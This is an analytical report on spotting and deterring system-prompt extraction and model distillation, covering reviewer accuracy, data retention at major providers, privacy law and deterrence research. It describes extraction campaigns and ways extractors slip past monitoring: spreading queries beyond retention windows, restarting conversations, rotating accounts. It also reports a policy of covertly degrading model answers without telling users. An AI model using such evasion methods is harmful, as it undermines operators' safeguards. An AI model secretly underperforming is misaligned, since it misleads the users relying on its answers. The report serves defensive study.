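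Debugging looks suspicious because developers use the same words as people trying to extract a prompt. In a simple classifier that *PIDS-Bench* tested, some of the strongest signs of an attack were the words "tool", "internal", "system", "guidelines" and "context". A developer whose chatbot keeps quoting the wrong returns policy might use all five in one message. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* notes that asking about guidelines is not malicious in itself, and that a request for precise wording may be ordinary clarification. The reviewer can check whether the account belongs to the operator's staff, whether the user is working on an application they own, and whether they already know the text they're asking about.

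Authorised testers behave like attackers, so their messages may be impossible to tell apart from an attack. At Uber, 17% of the sessions that reached human analysts were correctly detected but harmless, and these came mostly from the company's own offensive security and penetration-testing teams. 34% were malicious or harmful, and 49% were false positives, largely long sessions involving complex code. An attacker can also claim to be from the security team, so to confirm a test, a reviewer needs a record of who is testing, from which accounts and on which dates.

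### How reliable reviewers are

The best measurements of reviewers' work come from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions. One such team, at a supercomputing centre, had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. If all nine had spent eight hours a day only on alerts, they would have had about 11 seconds for each one on the quietest days, although software began handling some alerts automatically in 2020. But Yang and colleagues report that 65% of true attacks needed more than one analyst and that investigations afterwards took 53 days on average.

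Two minutes may also be too little for a chatbot alert if the reviewer has to find out who owns an account or whether a test was booked. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months spent in a university's security centre, where analysts spent most of their time gathering evidence from different systems and only a small part judging the case. An AI assistant that collected the evidence saved its most frequent users an estimated 30–50% of their time, though the comparison relied on analysts' own reports of how long manual work took. Analysts reused the assistant's output in more than 90% of cases. The output may have been good, but people in a hurry might also copy its mistakes.

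Even experts disagree about which earlier events help to explain an alert. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), two specialists marked these events independently. Their answers were identical in about 40% of cases and had little in common in about 20%.

Simple agreement rates can conceal this problem. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), two reviewers judged 693 alerts from a tool that looks for security flaws in code, and agreed on 98.3% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

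κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Almost all the alerts got the same verdict, so the agreement expected by chance was also 98.3% and kappa was zero. The reviewers may have been excellent, but their agreement was not evidence of it, because two people who dismissed every chatbot alert without reading it would agree 100% of the time.

People also miss a target more often when it rarely appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians who found certain cancers when half the cases were positive missed the same cancers when 1% were. A reviewer whose queue is 0.3% real attempts may be at least as prone to this. Fatigue also makes misses more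 likely. According to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, a trained analyst's ability to spot threats can start to decline in under 20 minutes, and attackers can exploit this by flooding the queue with harmless alerts.

An operator could insert known attempts into the queue to keep reviewers alert, but the breast-screening study found that inserted cases did not improve detection over having two people read everything. The operator could still use the inserted attempts to estimate how many attempts its reviewers miss.

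*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that experienced security analysts typically catch 85–90% of true attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. It attributes these figures to operational data, not a controlled experiment, so they are only a rough guide. At these rates, reviewers in the staged example would confirm 73 to 77 real attempts and wrongly confirm 204 to 306 innocent messages, so most of the people they judged guilty would be innocent. Chat transcripts may be easier to judge than network alerts, but human review doesn't remove the base-rate problem.

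### Choosing a response

The operator can respond more or less severely, and each response goes wrong in its own way:

| Response | Cost if the user is innocent | Risk if the user is an extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Silent logging | Somebody may read a private conversation | Extraction continues |
| Warning | Confusion, and perhaps reluctance to ask legitimate questions | The extractor learns what triggered it |
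| Usage limits | Heavy users can't finish their work | The extractor spreads requests over more accounts |
| Suspension | The user loses access, perhaps along with paid work | The extractor opens another account |
| Decision on appeal | A wrongful ban stands | The extractor gets back in |

Whether a given precision is good enough depends, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* argues, on the cost of the intervention and the harm it prevents. Let *C* be the cost of acting against an innocent user and *H* the harm prevented by acting against a real extractor. Acting is worthwhile when:

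precision > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a warning costs an innocent user $1 in time and annoyance and prevents an average of $20 of harm when the user is attempting extraction. The operator then needs a precision of about 5%, so even the 0.1% detector's 9% precision would justify an automatic warning. If a suspension costs an innocent user $200 and prevents $200 of harm when the user is attempting extraction, the threshold is 50%. Both detectors and the human verdicts calculated above fall well below that, so a suspension should rest on more than one marked message.

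An operator can automate a stronger response when the evidence is clear and a mistake is easy to undo. Uber's reviewers could not keep up with alerts about employees pasting credentials into AI tools, and by the time an alert appeared, the credential had often left the company. So Uber added a rule that blocks these prompts before they are sent. Of the rule's 212 flags, 206 were correct, and an employee whose prompt is blocked by mistake loses only one message.

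If a provider suspends an operator's account because one customer tried to extract the chatbot's system prompt, thousands of other customers may lose access to the chatbot. It would usually be fairer to ask the operator to deal with that customer, unless the operator itself made the attempt.

Appeals can correct some of these mistakes, preferably with a different reviewer. Anthropic's figures for accounts banned for any breach of its rules, not only extraction, come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and two later editions, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026):

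| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

Anthropic overturned about 3–4% of the bans that users appealed, or just over 0.1% of all bans. Neither figure is its error rate, because although many banned users probably knew why they had lost access, some innocent users won't have known how to appeal or thought it worth the effort. If 1% of the roughly 1.4 million unappealed bans in the second half of 2025 were mistakes, that would be about 14,000 wrongful bans, eight times the number overturned. A provider could get a better estimate by having a second reviewer check a random sample of unappealed bans.

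## How much to record and who may read it

A second reviewer can check a ban only if the provider still has the conversation that led to it. Nobody knows in advance which conversations will matter, so the provider has to keep many that it will never need. Its coverage, meaning how much it collects and who may see it, comes down to four choices:

| Choice | Extraction it helps to catch | Who loses privacy |
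|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic that software scans | A blunt request, such as one message asking for the system prompt | Everyone who sends a message, though the software needn't keep it or show it to anyone |
| How long the text stays on record | A slow attempt, spread over days or several conversations | Everyone who used the service in that period |
| How far the provider links accounts | A campaign run through many accounts | People who share a card, network or reseller with a suspect, and people who keep two accounts apart on purpose |
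| What reviewers may read | Ambiguous cases, such as a developer debugging a chatbot | Users with marked conversations, most of them innocent, and anyone they wrote about |

A provider can decide separately which messages to scan, which to keep and who may read them. It could scan every message and keep none, or keep everything for a month and let nobody read it. The decision about who may read messages also affects people who have never used the service. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a divorce also describes their spouse, who has not consented.

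A service can identify a blunt request from the message or the reply alone, without stored history. For slower attempts, the retention period determines how slowly an extractor must send queries to avoid detection. Suppose a detector needs 30 related queries, as AdvGuard's graph does, and the service deletes text after 30 days. An extractor who sends one query a day just reaches that minimum, but one who sends a query every two days never does, because the service has only 15 of them on record at a time.

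Users also lose more privacy the longer a service keeps their messages. The service in the earlier example receives a million messages a day, 100 of them extraction attempts. If it keeps messages for 30 days, it holds 30 million, about 3,000 of which are attempts, compared with 3 million messages in total if it keeps them for three days.

Older text is also useful once an investigation has started. In OpenAI's July case, the earliest activity dated from 1 July, and activity rose sharply on 24 July. An investigator who began that day with three days of text could have looked back only to 21 July, but 30 days of text would have covered the whole campaign.

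### Rules for personal accounts

OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to read consumer chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of model improvement removes only the last reason. A suspected extraction attempt falls under the first, so an extractor can't avoid review by changing a setting. OpenAI says it logs all staff access to user content.

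When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. It may also keep temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety.

The other large providers also reserve the right to review some chats, according to Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*. Google disconnects Gemini chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, but it can keep reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, so the chats that outside reviewers have read may be kept the longest. If a user turns off the "Keep Activity" setting, Google may still keep new chats for up to 72 hours and says some human review can still occur.

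Microsoft tells Copilot users that they can't completely opt out of human review, because it needs limited review to investigate suspected violations. Anthropic lets Claude users decide whether it may use their chats to improve its models, but makes an exception for chats that its safety systems flag. Anthropic generally keeps "incognito" chats for 30 days.

None of these settings keeps a conversation entirely private. Tom's Guide also warns that paying for a personal subscription doesn't change this, although business products often have stronger contractual protections.

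### Rules for business customers

Companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models can get stricter limits on what is logged. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to comply with the law or protect against harm. These logs may contain prompts, replies and the results of automatic checks. Approved customers can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, which leaves their text out of the logs, except in rare cases involving images and files.

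Zero Data Retention also prevents OpenAI's main text services from storing replies for an application to use later, which one of them otherwise does by default for at least 30 days. It doesn't cover every feature, so an application that asks OpenAI to store whole conversation threads will still leave text on OpenAI's machines.

OpenAI can withdraw both options for particular models and customers if it notifies them in writing. It then uses one of two substitutes, Private Retention or Safety Retention. It reserves Safety Retention for cases where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

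Anthropic took a broader approach with its most capable models. On 9 June 2026 it began requiring 30 days of data retention for "covered models", even for companies that previously had zero retention. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work.

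| Arrangement | Text the provider keeps | Who at the provider may read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | None after processing, except images that may show child sexual abuse | Nobody, except for those images |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's machines | Nobody, unless the law requires it; the same exception applies to images |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Text that automatic checks mark as a possible breach of its rules | OpenAI's reviewers |
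| Anthropic, standard rules for covered models | All prompts and replies for at least 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after an automatic flag |

Anthropic says its reviewers can't alter or suppress the log of what they open. This helps protect users if someone other than the reviewers checks the log.

The 30-day rule now has a large exception. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can temporarily use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero retention for their own internal applications, while Anthropic prepares a system that stores the records with the customer. Anthropic can withdraw this exception, for example in response to misuse.

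### What remains detectable with zero retention

A provider that keeps no text can still check it on arrival. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing zero-retention checks assess each interaction separately. Anthropic's real-time classifiers also cover zero-retention traffic. These checks can catch a blunt request or a reply that contains a known password.

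They may also catch some slow attempts, because each request usually includes the conversation so far. But the extractor can start a new conversation after every few questions. An extractor who controls the application can also leave out earlier messages.

Some evidence of an extraction campaign remains after a provider deletes the prompts. OpenAI treats account information, billing records and usage statistics as separate from customer content. A provider could therefore notice that one card pays for 200 accounts, or that the accounts all switch to a new model on the same morning, but it couldn't search the deleted prompts for a shared template.

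Zero retention also makes errors harder to measure. Reviewers can't reopen a flagged conversation to see whether the alert was right, or read a random sample of unflagged ones to look for missed attempts, so the provider has to rely on planted tests.

Zero retention may be less of a problem for detecting the largest distillation campaigns, because OpenAI has to approve customers for it and someone with a disposable email address and a virtual card is unlikely to qualify. It is more likely to hide extraction attempts by members of the public who use an approved company's chatbot. That company can keep its own records, and OpenAI makes it responsible for making sure its users follow the rules.

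### Keeping the records with the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems that look for patterns over time without giving their own staff the text. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. As OpenAI describes it, the process has four steps:

1. The customer stores its prompts and replies on infrastructure it controls, or on OpenAI's machines under an encryption key that only the customer holds.
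2. OpenAI's software examines related interactions together.
3. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, while the customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act, and the customer can choose to share the conversations if it wants to appeal.

Anthropic's equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, followed on 1 September, after business customers objected to the 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped to develop it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers can choose separately whether to store the data themselves, hold the encryption keys and have only software review the data. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company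 for storage and moving data. If a person needs to look at a conversation, TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* indicates that the customer's own staff should do it.

These systems still keep some information. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. In his view, OpenAI's design gives the provider the alert but leaves the customer to investigate the case.

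That arrangement works well when the customer is the victim. If an outsider tries to extract a bank's documents through its chatbot, the bank is in the best position to judge the conversation. The arrangement works less well when the customer is the suspect, as in distillation, because the customer then controls the evidence and has no reason to share anything incriminating.

OpenAI might act against an honest customer when an authorised test triggers an alert labelled as serious, and it couldn't discover the mistake without the customer's help. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives. OpenAI's announcement also gives no figures for missed misuse, so there is no measured comparison between its plan and ordinary retention.

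### Project Lily

People also read chats for reasons unrelated to security. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media in September, reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The aim was to improve the chatbot's replies, for example by making it flatter users less. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* confirms that this work is separate from manual safety checks. Any team that reads chats needs similar protections, whether or not it is looking for extraction attempts.

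IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that contractors read a conversation, summarise what the user wanted and rate several possible replies from one to seven. They don't see usernames, but they do see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user, which can include personal background and sometimes a location.

OpenAI first runs each conversation through a model called Privacy Filter, which removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. The company admitted to 404 Media that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", especially in short conversations. Such details are hard for any filter to catch. If a user writes that she runs the only bakery on a particular small island, her neighbours could identify her without seeing a name. A summary of her earlier chats would make her even easier to identify.

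The investigation shows that sensitive details reached contractors, but not how often. Even a good filter would miss many of these details across thousands of conversations. Suppose a filter removes 99% of identifying details and a typical conversation contains five. If the misses are independent, at least one detail would survive in about 5% of such conversations (1 − 0.99⁵), or about 490 in 10,000.

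404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer directly, but after publication it pointed to a help page that mentions human review to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old. So OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but a person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users probably didn't know about it. In some of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said secret.

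The setting that allows this use of chats is on by default for personal accounts and off for business and education accounts. Turning it off doesn't withdraw earlier conversations. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve Claude, but only for users who have turned on the relevant setting.

Meta faced similar questions a year earlier. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company deliberately limits the personal information contractors see, but that those on some personalisation projects may see certain personal details.

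### Finding patterns without reading chats

When redacting conversations that reviewers will check for extraction, it is better to replace each sensitive value with a consistent label, such as "PASSWORD-1", than to delete it. Deleting every password may delete the evidence that the chatbot leaked one. With labels, the reviewer can see that a value in the system prompt reappears in the reply without learning what it is.

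The same idea works for links between accounts. Software can replace each card number with a code that is always the same for that card. An analyst can then see that one code appears on 200 accounts without seeing the card number. Anyone with the secret key can reconnect the code to the card, so the analyst shouldn't have the key.

Another approach is to show analysts summaries that each cover many chats. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. A model writes a short description of each conversation. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarizes each group without private details. Clio discards groups that are too small and checks the remaining summaries for details that could identify someone.

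Anthropic said Clio helped it find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke its rules. A prompt template that distillers send through hundreds of accounts might stand out in the same way. But Clio protects privacy by discarding small groups, so it would also discard a lone person's attempt to extract a bookshop's system prompt. Summaries are therefore suited to finding campaigns, and an operator needs other checks for individual attempts.

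Clio's layers of filtering reduce the risk of exposing someone but don't guarantee a limit on that risk. Urania, a later design by Google researchers, adds differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change the result. It enforces this limit by adding random noise, which tends to obscure small groups first.

Checks can also run on the user's own device, so that the text never reaches a reviewer. Uber's rule against pasting credentials into AI tools blocks a prompt that contains them before it leaves the employee's control. This works well against accidents, because the employee doesn't want to leak the password. Someone trying to extract a secret could switch the software off or use another device.

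In sealed processing, a server decrypts text only inside protected hardware, runs an approved program on it and releases only the result. The company's staff can't read the text, at least in principle. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to read data from Intel's protected hardware, so privacy depends on the chip as well as the company's intentions. The result may also reveal something. An alert with an employee's name and the label "attempted credential theft" is damaging even if nobody has read the conversation.

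### Telling users in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to collect no more personal data than it needs, and to tell people why it collects the data, its legal basis, who will receive the data and how long it will keep them. An operator that monitors for extraction should therefore tell users that software checks their messages, that reviewers may read some of them, and when it deletes the records. It doesn't have to publish its detection thresholds. Stricter rules may apply if software alone makes decisions with serious effects on people, such as closing an account that someone needs for work.

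Removing names before review doesn't remove the duty to tell people who will receive their data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar case, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025. An EU agency had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without telling the commenters that Deloitte would receive anything. The court held that the duty applies before the transfer and depends on whether the organisation that collected the data can identify people, not on whether the recipient can (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

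Constantin concludes that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their conversations, whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote them. That seems right in principle, though the court was applying a separate regulation for EU institutions, with very similar wording, and didn't consider Project Lily. A dispute about OpenAI would probably depend on whether an old help page was clear and easy enough to find. An operator that sends redacted chats to an outside review company can avoid such a dispute by mentioning these companies in its privacy notice.

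### Monitoring employees

An employer has more power over its staff than a chatbot company has over its customers, so an employee may not feel free to refuse monitoring. European regulators therefore rarely accept employees' consent as a legal basis for it. The employer usually has to show that it has a legitimate interest in monitoring that outweighs the intrusion.

The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A company had read an engineer's messages on an account he had set up for work, including personal ones to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for private use of its computers. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life, even though the company had banned private use. It said that national courts should consider several questions:

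- whether the employer gave advance notice of the monitoring and its nature
- how much it monitored, and whether it read the contents of messages
- whether it had a legitimate reason, which must be stronger for reading contents
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee as a result, and what safeguards existed

National law can add conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council, which represents employees, has a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour.

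These questions affect which record an employer should open first. Anthropic's audit log is less intrusive than the Compliance API because it leaves out the contents of chats. An employer could scan prompts for company passwords and read a conversation only after an alert. Its notice should also explain anything staff might misunderstand, such as that putting a PIN on a ChatGPT conversation doesn't hide it from the employer's logs.

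### The dispute over wider monitoring

Anthropic argues for keeping more data because a provider can't look for patterns across requests it has deleted. OpenAI's Aleah Houze makes much the same argument in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Her example is a series of requests that look like separate pieces of research but together suggest preparation for a cyberattack. The distillation campaigns against both companies support this view, since the evidence of coordination came largely from comparing accounts.

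Objections to Anthropic's 30-day rule came from companies that handle other people's confidential information. Munish Kumar Sharma, chief information security officer at Wells Fargo, said in Help Net Security's article that the bank helped shape the rule's replacement because its industry needed it. OpenAI agrees that compulsory retention by a provider can conflict with such companies' obligations. Both providers also want to sell to these companies, which may partly explain their enthusiasm for privacy.

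Another objection is that a provider can't always keep its promise to delete chats. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* describes a court order of 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, that overrode OpenAI's normal deletion of chats after 30 days. The newspaper later sought 20 million conversations. OpenAI protested in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), and the Times replied that no user's privacy was at risk because the court had ordered anonymised samples under a protective order. As the defendant, OpenAI had its own reasons to resist, but the risk doesn't depend on its motives. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already warned that a lawsuit could force the company to produce users' most sensitive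 chats. Wider monitoring may also discourage ordinary users from asking legitimate questions.

Providers that face distillation have the strongest case for keeping conversations, because they need to compare many accounts over weeks. The case is much weaker for an operator whose chatbot holds only a system prompt, since most successful extractions in the Nevan audit took one message. The bookshop could scan every reply for protected text, keep flagged exchanges for 30 days and delete the rest after three days. Two named employees could read the flagged exchanges, and a log would record which ones they open. The shop would miss an extractor who spreads harmless-looking questions over several weeks, but that person could learn only how it calculates its discounts.

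## Whether knowing about monitoring puts people off

An operator that has to tell users about its monitoring may hope that the notice will discourage extraction. If it did, it would cost far less than paying reviewers. But the notice may also deter some innocent users from asking legitimate questions.

### Certain, severe and swift

Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, predicts that a threatened penalty will put people off more if they expect it to be certain, severe and swift. The effect depends on what people believe, so monitoring that nobody knows about can't deter extraction, even if it detects it. A notice that chats are monitored may deter people even if there is no detector, until they try extraction and nothing happens.

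In a simple version of the theory that ignores delay, a person makes an attempt when:

gain > perceived chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty

A bookshop customer might get $1 of amusement from seeing the chatbot's system prompt but lose $50 of store credit if the shop closed their account. They should leave the prompt alone if they think the chance of losing the account is above 2%. If the shop's only monitoring is having reviewers read one conversation in 1,000, the real chance is at most 0.1%, and the notice will deter this customer only if they overestimate it. Someone who would get the same amusement but has a throwaway account that cost 50 cents would try to see the prompt even if they were certain to lose the account.

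A threat can also lead people to limit their offending without stopping, which criminologists call restrictive deterrence. For example, a burglar who fears the police might spend ten minutes in a house instead of an hour. In *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, Testa and colleagues apply this idea to people who break into computers, drawing on earlier work by Gibbs and Jacobs.

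### Telling deterrence from other changes

If 100 people a month each make five attempts to extract a secret from a chatbot, and 40% of attempts succeed, there are 200 leaks. A filter that cuts the success rate to 4% reduces leaks to 20, even though people make just as many attempts. A monitoring notice alone could also reduce leaks to 20, by persuading half of the people not to try and the rest to give up after one attempt (50 × 1 × 40% = 20). An operator that counts only leaks can't tell whether attempts were blocked or deterred.

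| Change | What happens | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Fewer people make any attempt | The share of people who try at least once, with and without the notice |
| Shortening | People try, but give up sooner | Attempts per person, and the time between the first and the last |
| Displacement | Attempts move to another account, service or method | Links between accounts, records from other services, and a way to count attempts the detector misses |
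| Blocking | The same attempts continue, but fewer succeed | Separate counts of attempts and successes |

Displacement is the hardest possibility to rule out, because other operators hold much of the evidence. If extraction attempts on one chatbot fall by half, its operator can't see whether attempts on a competitor's chatbot rose by the same amount.

### Warning banners on attacked computers

A direct test would show a monitoring notice to randomly chosen chatbot users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Anthropic's February and September accounts of distillation contain no such comparison. The closest experiments involve people who break into computers.

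Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers for intruders to attack and displayed a warning banner on some of them, chosen at random. The banner appeared only after an intruder had broken in. They recorded 1,058 break-ins on 86 computers in their first experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in their second.

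The banner made intruders' visits significantly shorter, but it did not make them leave at once or make break-ins less frequent. It shortened repeat visits less on computers with high bandwidth. A fast connection is more useful to an intruder, so the greater benefit may have outweighed the threat.

A banner that appears only after a break-in can't prevent that break-in. Repeat intrusions are a fairer test of deterrence, because some of those intruders have already seen the banner. *David Maimon*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of Maimon's research, reports no evidence that banners reduced the number of repeat intrusions.

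In *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) recorded whether intruders typed commands into the computer after breaking in. During longer first visits, intruders were less likely to type commands if they had seen a surveillance banner. On later visits, the likelihood depended on both the banner and whether someone had typed commands before. According to START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, the banner did not reduce the total number of break-ins. Wilson and colleagues claim only "modest support" for restrictive deterrence.

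A University of Maryland thesis, *Restrictive Deterrence and the Severity of Hackers' Attacks on Compromised Computer Systems*, seems to describe the same experiment in more detail. The experiment ran for seven months on the network of a large US public university, using virtual computers with known vulnerabilities. The thesis reports an effect in the first and second sessions. If the effect fades after that, a chatbot notice might also become less effective once people get used to seeing it.

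Testa and colleagues found less evidence of an effect when they measured whether intruders moved around the computer's files or changed the permissions on them. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that a warning banner had no statistically significant effect on the probability of either. It also made no difference to how much intruders with administrative credentials moved around. Overall, there is reasonable evidence that banners shorten visits, mixed evidence on whether they change what intruders do during those visits, and no evidence that they keep intruders away.

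These results apply only partly to chatbots. Shorter visits would do little to protect a password that someone can extract with one message, and most successful attempts in the Nevan audit needed only one. They would help more against a distiller who needs thousands of answers. But distillers usually send requests through software, so they wouldn't see a notice in a chat window. An AI agent like the one in the Nevan audit has no account of its own to lose, although the person running it may.

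In other ways, a notice might work better on a chatbot. Users have often signed in and paid, so the threat of a penalty is more credible to them than to an intruder connecting through somebody else's computer. Some users also don't know that the operator objects to requests for its system prompt, and they may stop once they read the rule in a notice, which would be useful but wouldn't be deterrence.

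The banner experiments also can't measure displacement to other targets. Maimon and colleagues could record only what happened on their own computers, so an intruder who left early may have gone on to attack someone else's.

### OpenAI's warnings in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering and showed users only a filtered version of its reasoning. OpenAI warned some users who asked about the rest that they could lose access to the model for further violations. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users* (2024) reproduces one of these warnings, an email to Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla programmes that pay people to find flaws in generative AI.

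According to PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity*, Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, received a warning in the chat itself after telling the model *not* to tell him anything about its "reasoning trace". Another user claimed that the phrase alone triggered a warning. PC Gamer concluded that OpenAI was flagging certain phrases regardless of context. That seems likely from these examples, though there are only two.

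Warnings triggered by a phrase are a poor deterrent, because innocent people receive them and people attempting extraction learn which words to avoid. The warnings may also discourage people like Figueroa, whose work includes finding weaknesses before someone exploits them. Individual users' stories can't show whether extraction attempts fell, since that would require counts from before and after the warnings were introduced.

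A month later, in October 2024, OpenAI encouraged developers to distil its leading models through its own API, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*. The prohibition was therefore narrow, since OpenAI allowed distillation on its own terms. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, whose behaviour closely resembled o1's, though the resemblance doesn't prove that DeepSeek extracted anything. By July 2026, thousands of accounts were trying to obtain protected reasoning from OpenAI's models. The warnings may have put off some curious users in 2024, but they didn't end extraction.

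OpenAI now lists adversarial testing, model training, classifiers, API restrictions and investigations of coordinated accounts among its defences. Most of these are forms of blocking. The fall in successful extractions in OpenAI's internal test is no evidence of deterrence, because its automated attackers were supposed to keep trying.

### What distillers did after bans

Banning an account deters a distiller only if losing it harms the distiller. Proxy networks replace the accounts that Anthropic bans, so each ban reduces their capacity only slightly and briefly. Alibaba did the same on a larger scale when it moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first.

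Some of the penalty also falls on other people. According to Anthropic, the proxy services behind these networks create accounts with stolen credit cards and use stolen API keys, many of which belong to legitimate companies. If Anthropic bans one of those accounts or charges it for blocked requests, the owner of the card or key may suffer more than the distiller, and even a severe penalty won't deter distillers who can pass it on to someone else.

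Zhipu's campaign is the clearest example of a distiller giving up on a target. Zhipu first tried to obtain cyber capabilities from Claude Fable. Anthropic says its safeguards degraded these attempts, and Zhipu eventually abandoned them. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

This account comes from Anthropic and makes its newest model look good, but it is still a useful case. If Anthropic had counted only attempts on Fable, it would have seen them stop and might have called that deterrence. But Zhipu left Fable because its attempts weren't working, and it was apparently still willing to risk a ban, since it continued with an older Claude model.

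An absence of attempts can also be misleading. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, but the general public can't use either model. Distillers may be just as willing to attack these models but lack access to them.

Anthropic claims a fall of 90 to 99% in the data harvested, but this figure has the same weakness as the leak count in the invented chatbot example. The Straits Times writes that the safeguards sharply reduced extraction "attempts", but distillers could be sending as many requests as before, or more, and getting far less data from each.

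Some of Anthropic's newer penalties fit deterrence theory. Bans within two hours of the start of a campaign are swift, and charging for blocked requests raises the price of trying again. If the charges deter people, both blocked and successful attempts should have fallen after charging began on 24 September. A fall only in successful attempts would suggest that blocking, rather than deterrence, was the cause. Anthropic would also have to allow for changes to its classifier over the same period, and for distillers moving to other providers.

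### Announced and hidden measures

An extractor learns from each refusal that a technique didn't work, which is useful to an organisation that can test thousands of techniques. In one case that Anthropic describes, a lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

A provider can make replies less useful without telling the user. Techzine reports that Fable 5 conceals how it reached an answer and is deliberately unhelpful when it detects attempted distillation. A distiller who doesn't notice may go on paying for poor training data. But the measure can't deter distillers who don't know about it.

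Hidden measures can also upset honest users. In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Fable and Mythos included a policy of making the models less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development" without telling the user. Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry", after which Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible in Fable 5. The policy covered much more than extraction, so AI researchers had reason to wonder whether a bad answer was an ordinary mistake or a result of the policy.

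An operator can announce that it monitors for extraction and state the penalties, while keeping its thresholds and trigger phrases secret. People then have a reason to expect a penalty without being told how to avoid it.

### When ordinary users hold back

In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring the internet on a large scale. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney tested whether people avoid sensitive reading when they think someone may be watching. According to The Washington Times (2016), he compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", before and after the revelations.

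Penney found an immediate and statistically significant fall in traffic, but reports of its size differ. *Chilling Effects* (2016), from Citizen Lab, the research institute where he was a fellow, puts the fall at nearly 30%. Common Dreams' *Snowden Revelations Led to 'Chilling Effect' on Pursuit of Knowledge* (2016) puts it at 20%. The figures may come from different calculations, since an immediate drop can differ from the difference between long-term averages.

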